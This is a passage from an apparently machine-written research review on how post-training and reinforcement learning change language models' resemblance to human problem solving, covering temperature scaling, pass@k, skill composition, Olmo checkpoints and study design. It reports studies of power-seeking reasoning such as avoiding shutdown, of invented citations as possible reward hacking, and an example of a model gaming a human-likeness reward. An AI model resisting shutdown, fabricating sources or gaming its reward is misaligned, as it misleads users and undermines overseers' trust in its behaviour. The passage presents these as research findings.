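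The usual correction is temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature T above 1 reverses the sharpening described for the chess models and, like that sharpening, keeps the options in the same order. Researchers can choose the T that best fits one group of participants, then score the checkpoint on another group. They should fit one temperature per checkpoint, because a separate temperature for every task could hide real differences between tasks.

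Suppose people choose the left option 80% of the time in one gamble and 60% of the time in another. The table shows three checkpoints, with scores averaged over the two gambles and enough data to find the best temperature exactly:

| Checkpoint | Probability of left, gamble 1 | Probability of left, gamble 2 | Score before fitting | Best T | Score after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.59 |
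| Sharpened | 0.996 | 0.835 | 0.97 | 4 | 0.59 |
| Sharpened, with one preference reversed | 0.996 | 0.165 | 1.13 | 5.1 | 0.62 |

Fitting the temperature fully restores the sharpened checkpoint to the base model's score, so all of its apparent drift came from determinism. The checkpoint with a reversed preference recovers most of its loss, but no temperature can make it favor the left option in gamble 2. Its remaining loss of about 0.04 is a third of the difference between the best possible score and random guessing.

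In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tried this correction, temperature scaling, on 18 instruction-tuned models. They used more than 1,000 multiple-choice questions from American school tests and Cambridge reading tests for learners of English. Before the correction, most of the models, especially the largest, gave nearly all their probability to one option. After it, only a few very large models clearly beat a simple baseline that gave every right answer the same probability and divided the rest equally among the wrong options, and they did so on only one set of questions. Temperature scaling could lower the models' confidence in the right answer to match the students' success rate, but it couldn't make them favor the wrong answers that students chose.

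Säuberli and colleagues also tested base models and found similar results, with the instruction-tuned models slightly ahead. This seems to conflict with the loss that Binz and colleagues found after post-training. The difference may mean that much of such a loss is overconfidence, but the prompt in Säuberli and colleagues' study told the models to output only a letter, which may have suited the instruction-tuned ones. Säuberli and colleagues fitted temperatures separately for each set of questions, on the same data they used for scoring, so they describe their results as an upper bound.

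Choosing a temperature by guesswork is risky. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) tested six models on three datasets and found that the quality of temperature-scaled predictions depended heavily on the temperature. On one dataset, none of the temperatures tested produced predictions as good as those from the paper's own method.

Temperature scaling can also hide a gain in ability. It can lower the probability a checkpoint gives the right answer from 0.95 to 0.60, making the checkpoint look like an average student. Reporting the fitted temperature and the original accuracy alongside the corrected score would make this visible.

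### Prompt format

Developers train an assistant on conversations with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Plain text may therefore put the assistant at a disadvantage, and a chat layout may do the same to the base model. To separate the effect of the format from the effect of training, researchers can test both models in both formats. Suppose the negative log-likelihoods are:

| | Plain text | Chat layout |
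|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Post-trained model | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Post-training appears to have made the model worse at predicting people by 0.06 in plain text, but better by 0.08 in the chat layout. If each model is tested in the format where it does better, the post-trained one is worse by 0.02. Reporting only one of these comparisons would hide how much the conclusion depends on the format.

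Real models don't always do best in the chat layout their developers intended. The instruction-tuned models that Binz and colleagues tested were consistently worse at predicting people's behavior with their own chat layouts than without them. Chat layouts don't seem to explain overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models' confidence matched their accuracy less well than base models' did, whether or not the prompt used a chat layout.

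With a chat layout, researchers must also decide whether to put the participant's earlier answers in the assistant's turn or the user's turn. The same study tested whether a model is more confident in an answer when it appears in the assistant's turn. As its title indicates, models are overconfident in answers presented as their own. If the participant's answers appear in the assistant's turn, the model may therefore treat them as its own and assign higher probability to later answers that agree with them. Researchers should use the same placement for every checkpoint.

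### Reasoning before answering

Developers train reasoning models to write a trace before answering, so asking for an immediate answer tests them in an unusual condition. This could bias the result in either direction. The model may answer badly because it normally relies on the trace, or it may give a quick, intuitive answer that happens to match what people choose. But if only the later checkpoint writes a trace, any difference between the checkpoints could come from the extra writing.

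Researchers can test both checkpoints with and without a reasoning trace to measure how much the trace changes each checkpoint's score, and to compare them under the same condition. A base model can write a trace if the prompt contains a few worked examples, though these may also influence its method.

Calculating the probability of an answer is harder when the model writes a trace first. Different traces can lead to different answers, so researchers need to average the probability over many traces. Shen and colleagues estimated this average by sampling 128 traces per puzzle for their chess models. Using a single trace can make a model look far too certain. Suppose a model gives the left option a probability of 0.99 after half of its traces and 0.01 after the other half. The overall probability is 0.50. If people choose each option half the time, the correct log loss is 0.69, but scoring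 each trace separately and averaging the results gives 2.31. This mistake would make a reasoning checkpoint look much less humanlike than it is.

The proper calculation takes a lot of computation for long experiments. With 128 traces for each of a participant's 100 choices, the model would have to generate 12,800 traces to predict one person's choices. Using a random sample of the choices would reduce this, as long as the sample was the same for every checkpoint.

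### What the training text contained

A model's training text may include published experiments and their results. How this affects human-likeness depends on what the model learned from them. For example, an article about the bat-and-ball problem usually gives both the right answer and the common wrong one. A base model that has memorized the article might predict participants' mistakes without being prone to them. If post-training then made the right answer more likely, the model would seem to have lost a human habit of reasoning.

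As a control, researchers can create new problems of the same kind by changing the objects and numbers, collect fresh human answers, and compare the drift on the new problems with the drift on the published ones. If the drift appears only on the published problems, memorization is a likely explanation. Binz and colleagues restrict access to their test transcripts, which should help keep them out of future training text, but many of the experiments had appeared in journals before the collection existed.

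A second difficulty is that the training examples may be written by other models. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) used three public collections of mathematics problems with machine-written solutions. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral wrote the solutions for two of them as computer code, and a Llama model wrote those for the third in ordinary language. Training on such examples teaches a model to imitate other models rather than people. If solutions become less humanlike during supervised fine-tuning, the cause may be the style of the model that wrote the examples.

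The starting checkpoint may already have learned from the kind of text used in post-training. Zhao and colleagues put all three collections into pretraining, without chat markers, so their base models had learned from questions and answers before any post-training. They also point out that the developers of the Qwen models, which researchers often use for such studies, had not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in their pretraining data. If a base model has already learned from reasoning traces, comparing it with its post-trained version will probably understate how far such traces move a model from human methods, because some of the movement happened before the first measurement.

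*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues, shows that reward training can start from different kinds of models. For mathematics, the researchers compared reward-trained models with base models. But one of their coding models, DeepCoder-14B, started from a Qwen model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. They also found that some of a base model's correct answers to very hard competition problems were long and included self-checking, which could come from synthetic text in pretraining or from ordinary human writing about mathematics.

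The best control is a model whose training data are public. Binz and colleagues describe the Olmo 3 family as fully open, so researchers can look for instructions and reasoning traces in its pretraining text. They can also start the comparison from an earlier pretraining checkpoint, before most of those instructions and traces appear. Training small models from scratch gives researchers even more control, but those models are much weaker.

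### What does reinforcement learning add?

A drift that survives all these controls can still have several explanations, because researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does. Much of the dispute concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems. After reward training, it has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, but its pass@100 falls from 99% to 60%. The trained model is much more reliable, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

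Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, coding and problems with images. Reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its reward-trained version with 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

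Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training mainly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce. To test whether the trained model's less varied output could explain their results instead, they raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tested, so imitating a stronger model apparently taught it something new.

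Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that the base model rarely solved, at least one of its correct answers came with valid reasoning, so luck doesn't explain those results, though the check covered few problems.

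### Convergence on one pattern

Zhao and colleagues could trace patterns from pretraining into reward training because each of their three collections had a recognizable format. Once reward training began, their models quickly shifted to writing almost everything in one format. In the main run, this shift happened within the first pass through the training problems, at the same time as the largest gain in accuracy. Pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end.

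Reward training sometimes moved a model to a format that was less common or less accurate than another. One model began with 62% of its solutions in the Mixtral format and 28% in the GPT-3.5 format, and reward training moved it to the GPT-3.5 format. A second model, pretrained on twice as much Mixtral text, began with a similar mixture but moved to the Mixtral format and ended up less accurate than the first.

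The format of the solutions also depended on model size. Models with 150 million parameters usually settled on code, while models with 1 billion parameters tended toward ordinary language. Reward training on similar data could therefore make a small model's solutions look less human and a larger model's look more human, even though the larger model would still be imitating text that another model wrote.

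### New combinations of old skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reward training can teach a model to combine skills in new ways. They tested this with invented functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter, applying f and then g turns "cat" into "tacc". They first taught a model the separate functions, then used reward training on combinations of them. The model learned to handle combinations it hadn't seen, including longer ones. Training it to predict the next token on the same data did not have this effect.

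In an online account of the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the pass@k result holds only for tasks where the base model already does fairly well. If the base model almost never succeeds, even with many attempts, reward training has more room to add something. They also found that rewarding the separate skills wasn't enough, and the model learned to combine functions only when the training problems required it.

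*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a number puzzle like making 24 and sorted solutions by structure. For example, (1 + 2) × (3 + 5) is balanced, with two numbers on each side of the multiplication sign, while 3 × (5 + (2 + 1)) nests one calculation inside another on the right. Reward training helped models solve puzzles with structures they hadn't practiced. Models learned the balanced structures first and continued to have trouble with those nested on the right. Pass@k doesn't show this order of learning because it measures only whether an answer is correct.

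Whether models learn to combine skills in new ways seems to depend on the task. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models wrote programs to simulate moving objects. After reward training, they fully solved 60–70% of problems that combined familiar kinds of motion in new ways, compared with almost none before. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often solved over 69% of mathematics problems that tested one skill, but usually failed when a problem required two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practicing skills separately may not be enough for tasks that combine them, though practicing the combined tasks improved the separate skills too. In both *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe*, success stayed near zero on most problems that needed a completely different kind of solution.

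These results conflict less than they seem to. Reward training can strengthen only what a model produces at least occasionally. If a correct solution has a probability of 0.001, a group of 16 outputs contains one only about 1.6% of the time. The other groups earn no reward for correctness, so they provide no signal about how to improve. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models that went straight to reward training on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. With supervised training on combinations first, accuracy rose to about 40%, and reward training then raised it to about 50%.

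Reward training therefore seems to produce new combinations when the problems require them and the model sometimes succeeds by chance. There is much less evidence that it produces entirely new methods, although most of these experiments used small models and short training runs. Longer runs could build new combinations on top of earlier ones, and after enough steps the result might be hard to distinguish from a new method. Shen and colleagues also saw rare chess moves become the model's preferred moves on hard puzzles, which suggests that sharpening can't be the whole explanation.

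### Why the explanation matters

Suppose people and a base model add two-digit numbers by the same mixture of methods. The table shows three ways in which reward training could change the model, using total variation distance to measure how far its methods are from people's:

| | Columns | Rounding | Splitting | A method no person uses | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0 |
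| After sharpening | 92% | 7% | 1% | 0% | 0.42 |
| After convergence on another pattern | 20% | 72% | 8% | 0% | 0.42 |
| After learning a new combination | 29% | 17% | 12% | 42% | 0.42 |

The measured drift is the same in all three cases, but sharpening keeps the human methods in the same order. If temperature acted directly on whole methods, setting it to 5 would restore the original mixture almost exactly. The drift would then be a loss of variety and would stop once the model used columns every time.

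Convergence on rounding is different because the model's most common method has changed. This change may depend on the pretraining data, as it did for Zhao and colleagues, and a run with a different mixture of text might lead to columns instead. Researchers would need to repeat the run with other data before attributing the change to reward training in general.

Of the three changes, only a new combination of steps gives the model a method that people don't use. Each step might still be familiar, but no person in the sample combines them that way. Changing the sampling temperature would not remove the new method, and further training might add others, so the distance from people could continue to grow.

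Pass@k can't distinguish these cases, because all the methods give 85 for 47 + 38. Researchers could instead measure the probability the base model assigns to the later checkpoint's solutions. Yue and colleagues did this using perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-likelihood per token. On two competition problems, the trained model's solutions had perplexities similar to those of the base model's more typical solutions. They took this as evidence that the base model could already produce such reasoning.

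An average over a whole solution can easily miss a new combination. Suppose 499 of a solution's 500 tokens have a negative log-likelihood of 0.3, and the remaining token, which begins an unusual step, has a value of 7. The base model gave that step a probability of less than 1 in 1,000, yet the token raises the solution's perplexity only from 1.35 to 1.37. Examining the least probable step in each solution, as well as the average, would make a new combination easier to find.

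## How could one training run be measured from start to finish?

To distinguish sharpening from a new way of solving problems, researchers need to apply several measures to the same checkpoints. Most studies have used one or two measures on a few models, but there are now enough public checkpoints for a small research group to do more.

### Public checkpoints

The most complete source is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and releases the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of training. Base training has three stages: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected text, and an extension to long documents. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 checkpoints from these three stages.

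Three lines of models branch from this base. The Think models learn from example reasoning traces, then from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and finally by reinforcement learning. The Instruct models get the same kinds of training but answer without a trace. At the 7-billion-parameter size, they start from the Think line's supervised checkpoint (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026), so the two lines aren't independent. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base to reinforcement learning, with separate versions for mathematics, code and other tasks.

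RL-Zero gives the cleanest test of whether reward leads a model away from human methods, because no other post-training comes first. Models in the Think line already have much of their ability before reinforcement learning. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think* reports that the 7-billion-parameter model scored 94.4% on the MATH benchmark after supervised fine-tuning and 95.1% after reinforcement learning. The Think line is therefore useful for comparing checkpoints of similar accuracy.

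Olmo 3's main drawback is that its midtraining data already include instructions and reasoning traces. A study should therefore include the last checkpoint before midtraining as well as the finished base model. Even that earlier checkpoint has probably learned from some machine-written web pages, since the model's training data extend to December 2024.

Other releases have larger gaps. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) released thousands of checkpoints from the previous Olmo generation, but that generation's 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model solved only 4.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 80.6% for the latest Olmo Think model of that size. *Tulu 3* (2024) provides open data and recipes for post-training only, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that Tulu 3's roughly one million supervised examples come mainly from other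 models. In September 2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* announced checkpoints from every major stage of a new model's training.

| Release | Before post-training | During post-training | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Many checkpoints, from step 0 | None | No post-training |
| Tülu 3 | None | Supervised, DPO and final models | Starts from Llama 3.1, which lacks public pretraining checkpoints |
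| OLMo 2 | Many checkpoints | Every stage, with some steps of reward training | Weak on hard problems |
| Olmo 3 | Many checkpoints in three stages | Every stage, with many steps of reward training | Reasoning traces already in midtraining |
| Instella-MoE | Every major stage | Every major stage | Reward training aimed at following instructions |

### Choosing and checking checkpoints

The labels on public checkpoints can be wrong. Some Pythia-2.8B checkpoints had different step numbers but identical weights, so a study using them would have found no change even though training had continued. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) caught the problem by computing a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the contents do. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, dropped that model for the same reason. They also used only five checkpoints of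 Olmo's RL-Zero model for code, so a new study might have to repeat the run to get a detailed curve.

Researchers should also check which checkpoint each model was trained from. *Coopshift* (2026) compared base, supervised and later versions of seven models and found that one supervised model had started from a different checkpoint than the published base.

A study needs many checkpoints because comparing only the start and end of a run can miss changes in between. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think the same 76 tasks and measured how often the answers included reasoning linked to power-seeking, such as avoiding shutdown. The rate was 25% after supervised fine-tuning, 46% at step 200 of reward training and 12% at the end. The exact peak may be noise, since the checkpoints on either side scored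 34% and 38%, but every checkpoint from DPO to step 600 scored above 25%.

The change may also come before reward training starts. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested how well models distinguish human-written German texts from AI-written ones. Post-training made their answers worse on average, and in two models with checkpoints from each stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning. *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* provides 20 checkpoints from a rerun of this stage for Olmo 3. They are closely spaced at the start, when models change fastest.

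### A supervised branch for comparison

A fall in human-likeness during reward training doesn't show that the reward caused it, because the model also sees new problems and goes through thousands more updates. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) found that post-trained models invented citations far more often than base models, but concluded that attributing this to the reward would require an experiment that changed the reward during training.

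A feasible version would start two branches from the same Olmo 3 base checkpoint. One would receive reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics problems. The other would learn to imitate correct solutions that the base checkpoint had generated for the same problems. Using solutions from a stronger model would mix the effect of imitation with the effect of that model's style. A third branch could imitate solutions written by people, to show how much the source of the examples matters.

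Reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to generate answers, so branches with the same number of updates will differ in total computation. Researchers should match the branches on either updates or total computation, report the other, and save enough checkpoints to compare the branches at equal accuracy. They should also run each branch at least three times with different random seeds, because runs of the same method may differ.

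Rerunning only the post-training is practical because it starts from an existing model. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took 56 days on up to 1,024 processors, with about 47 of those days spent on the base model. *WildTrace* (2026) reran supervised fine-tuning, DPO and 450 steps of reinforcement learning with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retrained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from the end of pretraining onward, alongside a control with the same post-training settings.

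There are precedents for two more controls. TU Darmstadt's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* continued the original reward training for another pass through the data, as a comparison for a model trained on additional logic problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards on a series of OLMo 2 checkpoints. A random-reward branch would show how much a model changes when the reward doesn't depend on correctness.

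### Problems, people and a fixed plan

The study might use 240 new problems in six families, including sums, puzzles with several solutions and logic questions. Researchers would write or generate them for the study and keep them private until the end. Laubrock ruled out memorization by using unpublished chat messages that students had written for the research.

Suppose 300 adults each attempt 40 problems, giving 50 answers per problem. The researchers would report the participants' countries, ages and education, and record their answers, solving times and written working. A second sample of 150 people with mathematics degrees would provide 25 expert answers per problem. Some participants would repeat their problems two weeks later to show how much one person's answers vary.

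Each checkpoint would answer every problem 64 times, with the same temperature and limit on trace length, for a total of 15,360 answers. It would also answer without writing a trace. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* did this with the Think models by starting each response with an empty thinking section.

Researchers should publish the main hypotheses, measures and exclusion rules before they see any results. Naboulsi registered these for four experiments and published a hash of the 900 questions, so that any change to them could be detected. He later had to replace 45 court opinions that were too recent, but he followed a rule he had already registered and kept the original file. The registration also showed that the main test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size.

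The plan should also cover the measurement tools. Naboulsi's automatic judge, which looked up citations online, became less reliable during the study. Judging answers from all checkpoints together in random order would keep such a change from looking like a change in the model. In the study by Alparslan and colleagues, two model judges agreed on only 55% of answers at step 200 but 88% at the end, so the labels should be checked at every checkpoint.

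Anything fitted to a model's activations also needs a rule for when to refit it. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a probe to identify, from a model's activations, which item in a list went with a given name. During reward training on code, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 86% to 71%, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79%. So about half of the apparent loss came from using an outdated probe. A brain-alignment regression fitted only to the base model could overstate a loss of alignment in the same way.

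### From scores to an estimate of drift

The analysis should compare checkpoints problem by problem. Suppose a score varies across the 240 problems with a standard deviation of 0.25 at each of two checkpoints, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. Treating them as separate samples gives the difference in mean score a standard error of 0.023. Pairing them by problem reduces it to 0.010, because most of the variation between problems cancels out.

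Each score also needs a human standard. With m for a measure on which higher values mean greater similarity, and m₀ for its value when there is no similarity beyond chance,

relative score = (m(model, people) − m₀) / (m(people, people) − m₀).

A relative score of 1 means the model resembles people as closely as they resemble one another. The numerator and denominator must use the same kind of comparison, so if the numerator compares a model with the average of 25 people, the denominator should compare two groups of 25. Dividing by the same human score at every checkpoint puts different measures on a similar scale without changing whether each one rises or falls.

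To get an interval for the drift, researchers would resample both problems and people:

1. Divide the people at random into two halves.
2. Draw people from each half and problems from each family, allowing repeats. Dividing the people first keeps the same person from appearing in both halves and inflating the human score.
3. Score every checkpoint against each half, score the halves against each other, and calculate the relative scores.
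4. Subtract one checkpoint's relative score from another's.
5. Repeat these steps to get a bootstrap interval, as for error consistency.

Problems that come from the same template should enter or leave the sample together. Laubrock did this with each original text and the AI versions made from it. Resampling only the problems would show how the result might change with other problems, but not with other people. Neither kind of resampling can show how another training run would turn out, so the branches need repeat runs.

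### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The four checkpoints are the base model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning, and two points in later reward training. Method overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance between the model's mix of methods and people's. The "no similarity" value is 0 for the last three measures.

| Measure | Between people | Base | Supervised | Reward, halfway | Reward, end |
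|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 45% | 70% | 74% | 76% |
| Error consistency | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Difficulty correlation | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Method overlap | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Dividing by the scores between people gives the relative scores:

| Measure | Base | Supervised | Reward, halfway | Reward, end | Fall during reward (95% interval) |
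|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 (−0.05 to 0.45) |
| Difficulty correlation | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Method overlap | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.50) |

Comparing only the base and final models would give contradictory answers, since difficulty became more humanlike and methods became less so. The full curve shows that all three measures rose during supervised fine-tuning. During reward training, the only clear change was a fall in method overlap.

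Suppose a control branch also started from the supervised checkpoint and learned by imitation on the same problems. Suppose it reached 75% accuracy and its relative method overlap fell from 0.80 to 0.75. The estimated effect of using reward instead of imitation is then a drop of 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, so most of the change came from the kind of training rather than the additional practice.

The overlap alone doesn't show what replaced the human methods, so researchers should also report the share of solutions that relied on a method no participant used.

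### Patterns for four explanations

The next table shows how each measure should respond to each kind of change on its own. "Less random noise" means the model keeps the same order of preferences but follows it more consistently. "One human strategy" means the model comes to use a single familiar method for everything.

| Measure | Less random noise | One human strategy | Novice to expert | A method no person uses |
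|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the model's own answers | Rises | Usually rises | Either way | Either way |
| Prediction of people's answers, after temperature fitting | Same | Worse overall | Worse for novices, better for experts | Worse for both |
| First choice matches people's (including game moves) | Same | Lower where people prefer other strategies | Lower for novices, higher for experts | Lower for both |
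| Error consistency | Either way | Higher with users of that strategy, lower with others | Lower with novices, higher with experts | Lower with both |
| Difficulty correlation, corrected for noise | Same | Higher with users of that strategy, lower with others | Lower with novices, higher with experts | Usually lower with both |
| Mix of methods | Less varied, same favorite on each problem | Same favorite on every problem | Closer to experts' mix | A new category grows |
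| Readers' understanding of traces | Little change | Little change | Lower for novices, not for experts | Either way |
| Fit to reading times and brain recordings | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

Temperature fitting is the most useful test for a loss of noise, because it should restore the earlier predictions if only noise was lost. The mix of methods on each problem helps to identify concentration on one method. A model that has settled on adding in columns will use them even for 199 + 36, which a person who usually adds in columns may still round to 200 + 35. But the two changes would produce the same pattern if the base model already preferred columns on every problem.

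Without the expert sample, a standard technique from a mathematics degree could look like a method no person uses. Even with experts, a method may be missing because the sample is small. If none of 50 people use a method on a problem, up to about 6% of the population could still use it, at 95% confidence. Follow-up problems would help confirm that the model really uses a method that no one in the sample used.

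A model could become more expert and less varied at the same time, and several mixtures of these changes might fit the results equally well. A new internal method might also produce the same answers, difficulties and written steps as a human one, and then none of the behavioral measures in the table would reveal it.

### Do the measures agree?

The largest comparison comes from image recognition. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) examined 80 models with scores on 69 measures of similarity to human behavior or to recorded brain activity. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198, and some correlations between brain and behavioral measures were negative. Noise in the scores may have lowered these correlations, but they still give little reason to use one measure in place of the rest. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) makes the same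 argument about measures based on brain recordings and recommends combining several.

Results from language models are also mixed. Brain alignment and the link to reading times diverged during Pythia's pretraining. In the multiple-solution puzzles, models resembled people in which puzzles were difficult within each family, but not in which solutions they chose. On Psych-201, however, base models did better on both measures of prediction.

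The same measure can move in opposite directions on different tasks. Laubrock found that post-training made models' answers less accurate when they had to identify AI-written text, but corrected several base models' poor judgments about whether negated statements were true. These results measure accuracy, not human-likeness, but they show why an average over tasks could hide changes.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) offers a useful design for vision models, combining agreement with people's choices, error consistency, and a test of whether counting accuracy falls at the limit of human capacity. A similar test of human limits could help with language models. No study appears to have applied the full set of measures to the checkpoints of one language model, so it is unknown whether the measures would fall together during reward training.

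### When training targets the score

Developers could use any of these measures as a reward, but a high score would then be weaker evidence of humanlike problem solving. For example, if training rewarded a model for answering 147 + 255 with 392, a common human mistake, the model could learn to calculate 402 and subtract 10. Its answer would match the human error even though it had never forgotten to carry the 1. Testing the model on new sums might not reveal this, because subtracting 10 would produce the same error as a person would make on many of them.

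Naboulsi tested a similar problem with citations. He trained a preference model only on the citations' surface features, with no information about whether the sources existed. It scored post-trained models' answers above base models' 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. An answer could therefore score well by looking well sourced.

Training on one part of a task can also make another part worse. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments about the authorship of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages they now tended toward the wrong answer. A benchmark containing only news would have missed this decline.

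After training a model on one measure, researchers should test it on others that they didn't use in training. Centaur, for example, passed some tests of this kind and failed others.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many models is a mild form of the same problem. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions that are all equally humanlike, and each score has a standard error of 0.05. The highest score will, on average, be about 0.09 above the true value by chance. Testing the chosen version again with new problems and new people would remove this bias.
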